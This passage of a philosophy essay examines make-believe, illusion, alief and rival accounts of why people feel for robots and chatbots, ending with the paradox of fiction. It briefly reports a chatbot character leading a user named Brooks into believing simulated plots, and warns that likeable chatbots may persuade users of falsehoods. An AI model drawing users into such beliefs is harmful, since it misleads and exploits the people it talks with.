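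This is a good argument against delusion but a weaker one for make-believe, because people also dislike having a colleague in the room while they write in a diary, even if they don't imagine that the diary is listening.

The general argument has the same gap. Mallory says that people either believe they are engaging with agents, which would be delusion on an enormous scale, or make-believe that they are. But someone who buys a train ticket from an automated system may do neither, and may just have learned that typing "two adults" works.

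Mallory would probably count this as make-believe too, since the paper extends the theory to pocket calculators, whose users supposedly pretend to ask questions and get answers. If so, make-believe is too common to explain why people grow fond of robots and not of calculators. The theory is about meaning and knowledge rather than affection, so this is not really a failure. Mallory calls Sweeney's account "complementary", which seems right, because explaining companion robots requires a richer kind of imagining than explaining calculators does.

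Mallory also limited the theory to the chatbots of the time and allowed that later systems might have intentions. This matters more for the AI agents that Fisher describes in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*. They can complete a task by themselves, so it is harder to be sure that they have nothing like an intention. But a robot puppy's sentences could have literal meanings without the robot feeling anything, so its owner may still be making believe when she treats it as sad.

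### Between conversations

Some fictionalists suggest that users can imagine an AI character's life continuing between conversations, much as viewers of a weekly comedy assume that its characters have been sleeping, working and quarrelling since the last episode. The more users do this, the more attached to the character they are likely to become. An assistant that spends the afternoon arranging a meeting would encourage such imagining when it reports back. Users may pretend without consciously deciding to, for example by asking the assistant how the afternoon went.

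Robots complicate this because their bodies stay in view. After closing a chatbot's window, a user can imagine that the character is anywhere. An Aibo's owner can see it on its charger, so she can hardly imagine that it is out visiting friends. She can instead imagine that it is asleep, which explains its silence and lets her leave it there without guilt.

A talking robot can also say what it was doing, in the fiction, while its owner was away. If it greets her by saying that it has been wondering all day about her job interview, then in the fiction it has, even though it may have done no computation of that kind between her leaving and her return. It seems plausible that such remarks deepen people's attachment, but that psychological claim needs its own evidence.

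### Roberts on talkative AI

In 2026 Neuroscience News brought the make-believe view to a wider audience with *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. The article reports on "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds", a paper in *Philosophical Studies* by Tom Roberts of the University of Exeter.

Roberts argues against realists, who treat an AI system's fluent language as evidence that it has a mind. Many mental states seem importantly connected to a living body, including emotion, perception and the sense of one's own internal condition, and Roberts asks how a digital system could have them. Roberts then argues that someone who rejects realism can still make sense of what users do. Users often imagine or pretend that they are talking to someone with thoughts and experiences, as they do with more traditional fictional characters.

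Roberts also describes how these fictions differ from novels. They are interactive, the user and the system construct them together, and they involve the user, much as Rodney's game on the stagecoach involved him. They can also blend the real world with an imaginary one. The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* adds that the characters have no author in the traditional sense.

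The argument about bodies applies less clearly to robots. A robot puppy has touch sensors, moves around and may register that its battery is low. Roberts could reply that none of this makes its body alive. LilMilo's warmth is for the person holding it and does nothing to keep LilMilo alive.

Roberts thinks the fictionalist view explains why people confide in chatbots but have few qualms about wiping their memories or switching them off. Users know, in words quoted by the University of Exeter, that "little is at stake, morally speaking". Neuroscience News presents this as the solution to a paradox, which seems too strong because the paper makes a philosophical argument and doesn't survey what users feel. The lack of qualms also has a simpler explanation, which is that most people believe chatbots have no feelings. Fiction is needed to explain why people are fond of chatbots despite believing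 this.

According to the University of Exeter, people also don't worry that chatbots are lonely or bored while nobody is talking to them. This is slightly at odds with the idea that users imagine chatbots carrying on with their lives, since someone who can imagine her companion having a busy afternoon can presumably imagine it having a lonely one. Perhaps she can do so without worrying, as a viewer can imagine a character having a miserable weekend without wanting to check on them.

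Stacie Friend and Kris Goffin assess these views in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, focusing on chatbots that detect and imitate emotion. Critics of these chatbots worry about emotional dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. Some fictionalists are not very worried, but Friend and Goffin think the concerns remain.

They seem right. Fictionalism directly addresses only delusion, since a user who knows that a character is imaginary is not mistaken about that. But people can spend every evening, and more money than they can afford, on an online game while knowing that its world doesn't exist. Roberts also warns that a likeable but unreliable character may persuade users of things that are false or unethical.

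### When a language model writes the lines

Suppose a woman comes home to a robot puppy that runs on a language model. It tells her that it missed her, was sad, and has feelings just as she does. She has much less to make up than PARO's owner does, which raises the question of whether the make-believe is still hers.

People can imagine a character they did not invent. An audience contributes none of Hamlet's lines but can still imagine him. Similarly, the owner has lost much of her role in inventing the character, but she can still imagine that the puppy missed her without believing it. The case is therefore a problem for Sweeney's claim that the overlay is "entirely response-dependent", but not for make-believe in general. The depiction account fits the case better because it doesn't require users to invent the character.

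Clark and Fischer's account has a different problem, though. They assume that somebody is responsible for how people are to interpret a depiction, as Michelangelo was for *David*, but nobody at the robot company wrote the puppy's sentence or had it in mind. Fisher says that the developers are still the storytellers, because they design the agent's persona, goals and limits. Roberts denies that there is an author in the traditional sense, and Mallory's theory does not require one.

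These positions are closer than they look. Weizenbaum compared ELIZA's script to rules for an actor improvising on a theme. A company that writes a persona for a language model does something similar, though the owner's remarks also shape what the model says next. The main difference is that Weizenbaum could predict fairly well what ELIZA would say, whereas the puppy's makers can often only guess what it will say.

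A more serious difficulty is that the owner may also rely on the puppy for information, such as whether it will rain or whether its battery needs charging. Mallory's theory allows this, because people can apply claims made within the game to real life. But the puppy uses the same voice to say that its battery is low and that it was sad all afternoon. The owner has to apply only the claim about the battery to real life, and she can't tell this from the way the puppy speaks.

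Readers of historical novels face a similar task. They learn about Napoleon from *War and Peace* without coming to believe that Natasha Rostova existed. But they know they are reading a historical novel, and they can look Napoleon up. They also can't ask Natasha whether she is real, as they could ask a chatbot.

The puppy's owner can ask it whether it really has feelings, and she may mean the question seriously. A visitor to Disneyland who wanted to know how the actress playing Snow White really felt could, in principle, wait until her shift ended and ask her. A robot's controls are hidden, as Clark and Fischer note, so the owner has nobody obvious to ask. The puppy's answer could be part of the story or a report about the machine. The company could make the puppy drop the character and say that it is a machine without feelings, which would probably help. But a user who already thought of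 the puppy as modest or frightened could take that answer as part of the story too.

So the owner can keep treating the puppy's feelings as fiction only if she has some other reason to think they are fictional. Most adults probably have such a reason. PARO's owner also needed this background knowledge, but nothing PARO did contradicted it.

This can go wrong when a user does not treat the fiction a chatbot produces as fiction. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) discusses a ChatGPT user called Brooks, who came to believe a character named Lawrence even though their conversations followed plots familiar from science fiction. When Brooks confronted it, Lawrence agreed that "a lot of what we built was simulated".

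Mallory accepts that some people are deluded about chatbots, and we can't tell from a single case how common this is. But Brooks's case does show that a conversation can have all the features of a story without the user making believe. It is also a problem for the claim that engagement requires appreciation, because Brooks was certainly absorbed in what Lawrence said but apparently didn't realise that it was a depiction of anything.

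Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, doubt that such characters are make-believe. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck makes a companion of a volleyball that he names Wilson. Wilson contributes nothing to the friendship. A character in a conversation with a language model is different, because the best way to predict what it will say is to attribute beliefs and desires to it. Predicting this from the underlying computation would be hopeless.

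According to a theory of mind associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, anything predictable in this way has beliefs and desires. Keeling and Street conclude that the character plausibly has a mind, which arises in the exchange between user and model. They reject the suggestion that the user is just pretending on their own. But they do not try to show that Dennett's theory is true, and they take no position on whether the characters are conscious.

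The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver might process one step of the conversation and another in Virginia the next, with only the text to connect them. A robot's body would stay on the sofa while its words came from different data centres. Keeling and Street reply that the character was never inside any one model, so it can survive when the processing moves.

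One of Keeling and Street's examples suggests another way of looking at the puppy. In it, Roberta and Callum play *Dungeons & Dragons*, with Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as a bard. Attributing desires to the Queen helps predict what happens in the game, but Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind because the two players' minds explain the game more simply.

Whether the owner is pretending alone therefore depends partly on whether the language model itself has a mind. If it does, the puppy could be a role that the model plays, like the Queen, and she and the model would share the make-believe. If it doesn't, only the owner can be pretending, although most of the lines are not hers. And if Keeling and Street are right, the puppy has beliefs and desires of its own, and she is right to attribute them to it.

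Even then, the puppy might not be sad. Sadness is usually something one feels, and their argument does not settle whether these characters feel anything. An owner could accept the argument and still be making believe about the puppy's feelings, the main subject of Sweeney's theory.

### Who answers for "I missed you"

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions, promises and orders always create commitments. For example, a person who says "I'll wait up for you" entitles the listener to expect them to do so. When a chatbot produces such statements, it may be unclear who has taken on the commitment.

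A fictionalist could reply that nobody has promised anything, just as two actors who exchange vows on stage do not get married. This reply depends on everyone knowing that the exchange is fictional, so it is a poor excuse for a company whose robot sounds sincere to someone who may not know this.

Fisher therefore wants developers to make it explicit that an AI agent is a fictional individual, partly to prevent harms such as users becoming emotionally attached. Sweeney hoped for nearly the reverse, that seeing robots as fictional would let people enjoy their attachment safely.

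Fisher also suggests that an AI agent can be accountable "according to the fiction", even though it cannot truly be held to account. It is hard to see how this would help someone the agent had harmed, since a fictional individual cannot pay compensation. Fisher's other option, a fiction in which the agent is *not* responsible, seems more useful because it makes clear who is responsible.

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, argue that companies are morally responsible when using their chatbots leads to harm, even though they cannot perfectly control what the chatbots say. Companies keep some control over the chatbots after release and can monitor how people use them. The same would apply to a robot whose maker runs or updates the language model it speaks with. If an owner decides that her silent robot seal is pining for her, its maker can reasonably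 say that this was her own idea. But if a robot puppy tells her every evening that it is pining for her, and an update could stop it from saying so, its maker cannot reasonably say that the idea was hers.

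## Rival accounts: anthropomorphism, illusion and the intentional stance

When an Aibo trots after a ball and its owner says "The robot wants the ball," the make-believe view holds that she is talking about an imagined dog. She might mean several other things, and the rivals to fictional dualism disagree mainly about which one people usually mean.

### One sentence, several states of mind

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether to believe in the unobservable things in scientific theories, such as electrons. The positions in that debate also describe people's attitudes to a robot's mind.

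A realist about the Aibo's wants believes that it literally wants the ball, as a dog would. An eliminativist believes that it has no wants, and might say "the Aibo wants the ball" only to amuse a child. A reductionist agrees that it has no wants but thinks some fact about the machine makes the sentence apt, such as its software having selected the ball as a target. A fictionalist believes that the robot wants the ball only within a story or game, just as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street only in the stories.

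The owner might also have no opinion about whether Aibos want things. Or she might be an instrumentalist, who guesses where the robot will run by assuming it wants the ball. She need not believe the assumption, just as a mathematician can assume something for a proof while thinking it false.

Some of these positions are compatible. Sweeney's typical user is an eliminativist about the machine and a fictionalist about the character. People can also take different positions on different mental states. They might believe that the Aibo recognises them but only imagine that it is fond of them.

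Psychologists often say that people "attribute" mental states to robots, but this leaves open which of these positions people hold. The ambiguity is a problem because a person can say that a robot wants something without meaning it literally, but it is hard to see how anyone could *believe* it non-literally.

### Anthropomorphism as mistaken belief

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, especially mental states, to something that is not human. Some writers also claim that people who do this with robots mistakenly believe the machines have feelings. If so, the Aibo's owner is a realist who is wrong, whereas an owner who only makes believe that the robot has feelings does not make this mistake.

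People can hold this belief even if they wouldn't admit to it. Kate Darling thinks that someone can know better intellectually and still intuitively believe that a robot has an inner life. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz wrote that the colonel could only have objected to the mine robot's test because he had projected some agency, and possibly feelings, onto the robot.

Sceptics reply that neither behaviour nor language shows that people have this belief. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of a circle and some triangles moving around. Viewers readily described the shapes as having emotions such as anger and fear, but it is very hard to accept that they thought triangles had feelings. Defenders of the belief account often say that the same mental process is at work whether an object is barely or strikingly humanlike, so they have to explain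 why it produces a false belief about robots but not about triangles. Robots may be more convincing, but that needs separate evidence.

Defenders also compare robots with animals, arguing that people understand a dog by projecting human feelings onto it and do the same with a robot. But people may learn what loyalty is partly from dogs, and what pain is partly from injured animals, rather than learning both from humans and later applying them to animals. If so, ordinary dealings with dogs involve little projection and are a poor model for how people understand robots.

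Another possible explanation of the behaviour is absorption, as with films. Someone who cries while describing a film and then laughs at himself for crying never believed that the heroine suffered. He was absorbed in the story for a while. The same may be true of a person who pities a robot and shrugs a minute later.

Sceptics sometimes add that most people would find it senseless, not just false, to say that a machine feels joy. This claim seems less convincing now that robots hold conversations and philosophers seriously debate whether language models have minds.

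These arguments put the burden of proof on those who think users are mistaken, but they do not rule out that some users are. They also weaken the case for fictional dualism, because the same behaviour is no better evidence of make-believe than of mistaken belief.

A more serious problem for Sweeney is that people may not need a fiction to see distress in a robot. They call a weeping puppet sad because it looks sad, much as they call a tune sad, without believing that the puppet has feelings or making up a character for it. They might see distress just as easily in a robot that cries and writhes. The fictional overlay seems more necessary for explaining pity for a Roomba, which has no face and makes no sound of distress.

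### Trait attribution

The trait attribution approach concerns when and how much people treat something as having humanlike characteristics. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors matter: people draw on their knowledge of humans because they know less about other agents, they want to make sense of things that are hard to predict, and they want company. A lonely person with an erratic robot should therefore be especially inclined to anthropomorphize it.

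Researchers in this tradition often ask people for ratings. In one study discussed by Clark and Fischer, people rated characters including a baby, a frog, God and a robot on "experience" (such as hunger, pain and fear) and "agency" (such as memory and self-control). The robot scored low on experience and moderately on agency.

Clark and Fischer think this approach leaves three things unexplained about the robot Smooth and the Danish friends: why Beth returned the robot's toast when the other two ignored it, why she suddenly started speaking Danish to them in front of it, and why she responded to its "Cheers!" but overlooked its lack of arms.

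Yochanan Bigman, Nicholas Surdel and Melissa Ferguson, in a commentary published with the paper, answer all three points. People differ in how much humanness they attribute to pets, to fictional characters and even to other people. They revise their impressions during a conversation as they learn more, and they are always more sensitive to some features of a person than to others. Since all this happens between humans, the same psychology can explain how people treat robots without a separate theory of depictions.

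The simplicity is an advantage, but the answers are very general. That people differ doesn't explain why Beth in particular raised her glass, though Bigman and colleagues fairly point out that the depiction account can't predict this either. Beth's sudden switch is a bigger problem for their account. She seems to have learned nothing new about Smooth between toasting it and talking about it in front of its face, so it is unclear why she would have attributed less of a mind to it. They concede that people sometimes seem to suspend disbelief knowingly, and that their approach does not address the role of intention in this.

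In *On depicting social agents*, their reply to the commentaries, Clark and Fischer (2023) object that people interact with individuals, and that an individual is not a bundle of traits. This is true but doesn't seem to undermine the approach. I can think my neighbour is stubborn without thinking she is only a bundle of traits, and an owner can do the same with her robot.

Clark and Fischer's other objection is better. In one study, people rated how far various gadgets had free will or minds of their own. The gadgets included Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner, and Pillow Mate, a pillow that can give a hug. Clark and Fischer think the raters must have taken the questions metaphorically, and would have said no if asked whether a pillow *literally* had free will. They do not test this, but it is quite plausible, and if it is right, high ratings are weak evidence that people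 believe gadgets have minds or free will.

Trait attribution may be compatible with make-believe. Bigman and colleagues include fictional characters among the things people attribute humanness to, and readers do not believe these characters exist. So "attributing" a trait can mean imagining it. The approach helps explain when people will treat a robot as having a mind, but not whether they believe it has one.

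### Automatic responses

In 1996, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set out the media equation, the thesis that people respond to computers and other media by the same social rules they use with each other, and do so "automatically and unconsciously". In one experiment, a computer taught people facts in either a male or a female voice. Clark and Fischer report that people who heard the male voice said the computer knew more about technology than about romance, while those who heard the female voice said the reverse.

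Presumably none of these people believed that the computer was a man or a woman, and they were not pretending that it was. The media equation differs from both mistaken belief and make-believe because the social response comes first, whatever the person thinks about the machine.

The roboticist Frank Förster and two colleagues describe a case that illustrates this. A man was teaching the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike humanoid robot. Over several sessions he spoke mostly in single words because he thought this would suit its learning algorithm. But when Deechee said "done" at the wrong moment, he blurted out "no! don't say done!" He was apparently reasoning about Deechee as a machine and, at almost the same time, scolding it as if it were a child.

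Reeves and Nass originally wrote that "all people" respond this way, which seems too strong, since Beth's friends never answered Smooth. Automatic responses are also usually brief, so they might explain why someone thanks a robot, but not why she keeps it for ten years and celebrates its birthday.

The robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck thinks Clark and Fischer oversimplify Reeves and Nass's thesis by summarising it as "media = real life", because Reeves and Nass would agree that everyone knows films are only films. On that reading, their thesis is quite close to the depiction account. Clark and Fischer also accept that some responses are automatic, such as a lurch in the stomach when an IMAX camera flies over a ridge, and say that good depictions exploit them. This concession is reasonable, but it makes their account harder to refute, because a fast, involuntary reaction to a robot no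 longer counts against it.

### Illusion and alief

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. One line looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both and knows they are equal.

Perhaps robots are like this. An owner's Aibo still looks happy to her even though she knows it is not. She is under an illusion but has no false belief. She isn't pretending either, just as someone who looks at the two lines isn't pretending that one is longer.

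The analogy covers how robots look but not what people feel and do about it. Tamar Szabó Gendler's notion of alief covers all of these. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) characterises a typical alief as a mental state with "associatively-linked content that is representational, affective and behavioral". Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers an appearance, a feeling and a readiness to act, all together.

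Her first example is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it is safe, or they would not step onto it. But some cling to the side because they also *alieve* that they are unsafe, meaning that the sight of the drop triggers fear and an urge to retreat.

Gendler uses an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin to argue that alief is not just imagining. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. They then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Many were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle. The word "cyanide" apparently put them off, even though they did not believe that the bottle held poison and the label prompted them to imagine that it did not.

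People can imagine nearly anything they like, but they cannot alieve at will, because aliefs depend on associations that experience and evolution have built up. According to Gendler, someone who alieves the opposite of what she believes also falls short of a norm of coherence, whereas someone who merely imagines it does not. So there is something slightly wrong with an owner's tenderness towards her robot if it is an alief, even though she has no false beliefs, but not if she is making believe.

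Alief fits the colonel's horror at the mine robot very well, but not the behaviour of the woman who took out her Pleo's battery to spare it pain. Aliefs set off habitual responses such as flinching, and she had worked out that a dinosaur without a battery could not suffer. Nor would alief explain why Sweeney's imagined PARO, Snowy, has a sense of humour. It seems more likely that alief often prompts the initial feeling and imagination produces the rest of the response. Similarly, Clark and Fischer think that perceptual illusions, such as hearing Asimo's voice come from its mouth when it actually comes from its chest, help people become absorbed in a depiction.

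Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, calls alief a controversial new category and notes that others think belief can explain the same conflicts. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely endorse a claim whenever they consider it, but whose spontaneous reactions and decisions conflict with it. For example, an owner might say that her Aibo feels nothing but apologise every time she trips over it. She does not believe that it has feelings if her beliefs are whatever she sincerely endorses, but this is much less clear if they also depend on how she generally behaves. So the disagreement between the alief account and the mistaken belief account is partly about what counts as believing.

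### Prediction, and social capacities that robots really have

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what something will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and working out what it would be rational for it to do. In the design stance, one instead assumes that it will work as its designers intended. Keeling and Street relied on the further claim that anything whose behavior can be predicted using the intentional stance has beliefs and desires. But a person can use the strategy without accepting that claim, as instrumentalists do.

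In another of the commentaries, Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman describe a pedestrian who wonders whether a driverless car has seen her and intends to stop. She is not playing a game, since it would be unsafe to step into the road on that basis, and she need not think that the car feels anything. Clark and Fischer reply that this is not a social interaction, because she and the car are only trying to predict each other. Their reply seems a little convenient, but it does point to what the intentional stance leaves out. Assuming that the Aibo wants the ball helps its owner predict its movements, but it doesn't explain why she feels sorry for it when the ball rolls under the sofa.

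The philosopher Johanna Seibt proposes that people often engage in *sociomorphing*, or perceiving a robot's actual, non-human social capacities. Smooth, for example, can approach someone, turn to her and present a glass of water. Beth could recognise this as a simple kind of offering without pretending anything or imagining a human mind behind it. Seibt therefore objects to the assumption that people experience robots only as depictions.

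Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, used the term *quasi-other* for a technology that people encounter as something facing them, more than an object but less than an animal or a person. Many robot owners would probably recognise the description. But the term only names the in-between status that makes robots puzzling, and does not explain how people come to give robots that status.

### Are robots real social agents?

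Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, argue that the idea of a depiction matters little once someone is face to face with a robot. They compare robots with actors in a haunted house. Visitors would laugh if asked before or after the tour whether the werewolves were real, but they scream and run when one chases them down a dark corridor. Similarly, when experimenters told participants to switch off a pleading robotic cat, the participants bargained with it and apologised. Eng and colleagues conclude that people treat robots as agents with minds, though with less capacity for feeling than humans have.

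The haunted house seems to support the weaker conclusion that knowing a threat is unreal does not prevent fear, which defenders of alief and of make-believe both accept. A visitor who screams at a werewolf does not call the police afterwards or warn the people in the queue, which suggests she knows the werewolf is not real.

Clark and Fischer reply by distinguishing "real" from "realistic". They argue that only something artificial, such as an artificial tree, can be realistic, so a humanoid robot that can be a realistic social agent is not a real one. They add that saying people *see* a robot *as* a real agent implies that it only looks like one, so Eng and colleagues seem to agree that robots are depictions.

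This last step does not work. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote mistakenly sees it as real money, not as a depiction of money. The distinction between real and realistic concerns what robots are, whereas Eng and colleagues make a claim about how people treat them.

Researchers also differ over what makes a social agent or interaction "real". Clark and Fischer define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans, which rules out robots. Guido Orgs and Emily Cross say that Smooth performs a genuine social interaction because it really does offer someone a drink. Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi suggest that people might see robots as genuine agents with limited mental capacities and limited moral worth. Someone who thinks this is not pretending, and whether she is mistaken depends on which capacities she has in mind. This view may be the strongest rival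 to the make-believe account for the newest robots, which can do many of the things that people once had to imagine.

Nathan Caruana and Emily Cross explain why many users might have no settled view. A puppet's strings and a ventriloquist's presence remind the audience who is in control, but a robot's workings are hidden, and many people do not know what robots can do. If so, explaining how the robot works should change some people's attitudes and not others', depending on which account fits them.

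Bartneck complained in 2023 that no experiment had yet shown that the depiction account does better than its rivals. Few proponents of any account have said exactly what they would expect, so the predictions below are inferences. The case of selling the robot assumes that the buyer will look after it. Sociomorphing and the quasi-other are left out because they are too broad to yield clear predictions.

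| Account | The user learns how the robot works | The robot breaks down | The user sells the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-believe | Little changes, because she already knew it was a machine | She notices the machine, then stops playing or makes the fault part of the story | She may miss the character but does not worry that the machine will suffer |
| Mistaken belief | She is surprised, and her concern weakens if she accepts the explanation | She is alarmed, as she would be for a sick pet | She feels guilty and worries about how it will cope |
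| Trait attribution | She attributes less of a mind to it if its behaviour now seems easier to explain | She may attribute more of a mind to it, because it is now unpredictable | Her reluctance depends on how much feeling she attributes to it |
| Media equation | Her social responses continue | They fade if it no longer speaks or moves | She may be polite to it as it leaves; no clear prediction about regret |
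| Illusion or alief | It still seems to have feelings, and she still reacts | She flinches if the fault looks like an injury | She feels a pang if it whimpers, despite knowing better |
| Intentional stance | She may predict it from its design instead | She looks for a fault, because its supposed wants no longer predict what it does | No particular feeling follows |

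## Is it coherent to feel for a mind one does not believe in?

Suppose a woman called Marta owns an Aibo. She says goodnight to it every evening, and when she works late she worries that it is lonely. After four years she moves to a smaller flat and sells it to a stranger. If anyone asks, she says the Aibo is a machine and feels nothing.

Someone who calls Marta incoherent might mean that her beliefs contradict each other, that her feelings do not fit anything, or that what she does at one time makes no sense given what she does at another. These need separate tests, because people can pass one and fail another. A man who is terrified of house spiders but knows that they are harmless has consistent beliefs and an unfitting fear. A smoker who is rightly afraid of lung cancer has consistent beliefs and a fitting fear, but acts against them by buying another packet.

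Marta passes the test of belief if she only imagines that the Aibo is lonely, because imagining this does not conflict with believing that it feels nothing. But "worries" is an awkward word for this, because people normally worry about things they think might be true. A mother who worries that her son is lonely at university thinks he may well be. If Marta worries in this sense, she thinks the Aibo might have feelings, and she is not simply making believe.

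That would not make her beliefs inconsistent either. She could think it very unlikely, but not impossible, that the Aibo feels something. In that case, selling it to a stranger carries a small risk of harming it, and she should at least ask who the buyer is. If she is making believe, her worry is more like that of someone reading *Pride and Prejudice* for the third time who still worries that Elizabeth will not marry Darcy.

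### The paradox of fiction

It is harder to say whether Marta's feelings fit anything. Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of question using novels and plays. Friend (2022), in *Emotion in Fiction*, traces the debate to two papers from the 1970s, one by Colin Radford and one by Kendall Walton. Radford's was half of an exchange with Michael Weston. Radford and Weston, in *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?*, disagree about whether it makes sense to pity someone who never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* sets out the problem in its usual modern form, as three claims:

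1. People have genuine emotions about fictional characters.
2. They do not believe that these characters exist.
3. People can have genuine emotions only about things that they believe to exist.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

There is good evidence for the first claim. Clark and Fischer describe an experiment in which 150 students watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*. About a fifth of them cried, and the rest showed bodily changes consistent with sadness. They were sad about a bereaved mother in the story, not about Sally Field, the actress who played her. The second claim is hard to deny, since nobody in the audience tries to console the mother.

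Radford's examples make the third claim plausible, though it sounds strange in the abstract. In one, a man tells you a harrowing story about his sister, and you feel sorry for her. Then he tells you that he has no sister. You may be embarrassed or annoyed, but you cannot go on feeling sorry for her.

The robot version is slightly different because Marta knows the Aibo exists but does not believe it has a mind. The three claims become that she is genuinely sorry for the Aibo, that she does not believe anyone is there to be lonely, and that people can be genuinely sorry only for someone they believe to be suffering.

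Another of Radford's examples is closer to the robot case than Anna Karenina is. An actor invites a friend to watch him simulate agony, then writhes and moans. Radford thinks the friend cannot be moved as long as he is convinced that it is only acting, although after a while he may start to wonder whether the actor is really in pain. A whimpering robot is similar, since a real body in the room shows signs of pain without being in pain. If Radford is right about the actor, people who know how robots work should not be moved by the whimpering either. But when participants in Kate Darling's workshop heard a Pleo robot dinosaur whimper as it was breaking, most giggled nervously and felt distinctly uncomfortable. Sweeney quotes Darling as saying that everyone in the room was fully aware that the robot was only simulating pain.

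### Four answers

Radford accepted that people are moved by characters they know to be fictional. He considered six explanations that might make this coherent, rejected them all, and concluded that it "involves us in inconsistency and so incoherence". One explanation was that audiences forget they are watching a play. He replied that this "turns adults into children", who shout warnings at the stage and try to climb onto it. Another was that people who weep for Anna Karenina are really weeping for people who have suffered as she did. He replied that they weep for *her*, even if they would not be moved by a story that resembled nothing in real life. The same reply applies to the suggestion that Marta is really sad about living dogs whose owners leave them alone all day.

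Readers disagree about what kind of inconsistency Radford had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think he meant that people both believe and disbelieve in the character at the same time, while Fabrice Teroni thinks he meant only that the emotion ought to disappear once people remember that the character is fictional. Teroni's reading seems better, because Radford says people can weep for Mercutio without believing, even for a moment, that he is real. On this reading, Marta's beliefs are consistent with each other, but they ought to make her feelings disappear.

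According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction*, Radford spent two decades defending his claim that feeling for fictional characters is irrational, but he did not think the charge was very serious. He compared weeping for Mercutio to the little jump a tennis player gives when his shot is heading into the net, as if to lift the ball over. If Marta's tenderness is no more irrational than that, its irrationality is probably not a serious problem for her.

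Weston replied that Radford had shown only that belief is necessary in some circumstances. The man in the bar offered his story as fact, so the pity ended when it turned out to be false, but nobody offers *Romeo and Juliet* as fact, so its audience has no such discovery to make. This seems right, and it suggests a condition for Marta. If the seller told her that Aibos really get lonely, her pity is like pity for the non-existent sister, and it should stop when she learns the truth. If she treated the loneliness as part of a game from the start, learning how the robot works gives her no reason to stop pitying it.

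Walton rejected the first claim. In his example, Charles is watching a horror film in which a slime advances on the audience. His heart pounds and he clutches his chair, but Walton says he is not afraid of the slime because he does not believe he is in danger. Walton calls what Charles has quasi-fear. Stock (2006), in *Thoughts on the 'Paradox' of Fiction*, explains that people who have quasi-emotions imagine them to be genuine. Similarly, Marta would have a pang that she imagines to be pity for her dog.

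This makes Marta coherent, but only by denying that she pities the Aibo at all. Many people find that hard to accept because the feeling seems real to the person who has it. Walton's view is attractive partly because it explains why people do not act on their feelings about fiction. That creates a difficulty with robots, because if Marta leaves work early out of pity for the Aibo, it is less clear why her pity is only "quasi".

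Peter Lamarque rejected the third claim. On his view, Charles is really afraid, and the thought of the slime frightens him. A thought can frighten someone who does not believe it. Many people, for example, feel afraid when they imagine falling, even while standing safely behind a railing. So Marta can be moved by the thought of a dog waiting in a dark flat. *Fictional dualism* needs an answer of this kind rather than Walton's, since Sweeney says that the distress people feel about fictions is "very real".

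*Responding to Fiction with Emotion and Imagination* questions one detail of Lamarque's view, the claim that Charles fears "the imagined slime" but does not literally fear the slime. The difference is hard to see, since fearing the slime in a cinema may just be fearing an imagined slime. A similar question arises for Marta, who pats the actual Aibo and not a thought. But she can pat it because it is the prop on which her thought depends, just as a child who is sorry for her doll's imaginary broken arm can bandage the real doll.

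Tamar Szabó Gendler and Karson Kovakovich went further and argued that emotions about fiction can be both genuine and rational. To plan well, people need to feel something about outcomes that may never happen. Someone choosing between two mountain roads imagines going over the edge on one, shudders, and takes the other. They drew on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work with brain-damaged patients, who lacked such reactions and made bad decisions. If they are right, Marta's pity for an imaginary dog would come from a capacity she could not easily do without.

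The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is debatable whether these benefits extend to emotions about fiction. Even if the capacity is valuable, not every use of it has to be. A good smoke alarm sometimes goes off when someone makes toast. (Gendler's later notion of alief is less flattering to Marta, but it best fits reactions such as flinching.)

It seems best to give up the third claim, as Lamarque and Gendler do. Radford's examples support it only for stories that somebody presents as true, and mountain drivers clearly feel real fear about something that is not happening. But this shows only that Marta can have a genuine emotion about an imagined dog, not that her emotion is the right one to have.

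### When pity for a robot fits

There is more than one standard for judging whether an emotion is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for Stacie Friend, an emotion is correct only if its object exists. By that standard Marta's pity is incorrect, but so is everyone's pity for Anna Karenina, and an incorrect emotion need not be irrational. Teroni's standard is more useful for telling good responses to fiction from bad ones. On his view, an emotion about a character is correct if it corresponds to what is true in the story. A reader is right to fear for the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* if they are in danger in the story, but wrong to pity Anna Karenina for her poverty, because she is not poor in the novel.

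By Teroni's standard, we need to know whether the Aibo is lonely in the fiction. If its eyes have turned red, which signals sadness, pity clearly fits. Loneliness is harder to establish, because an Aibo alone in a flat may just be lying on its charger.

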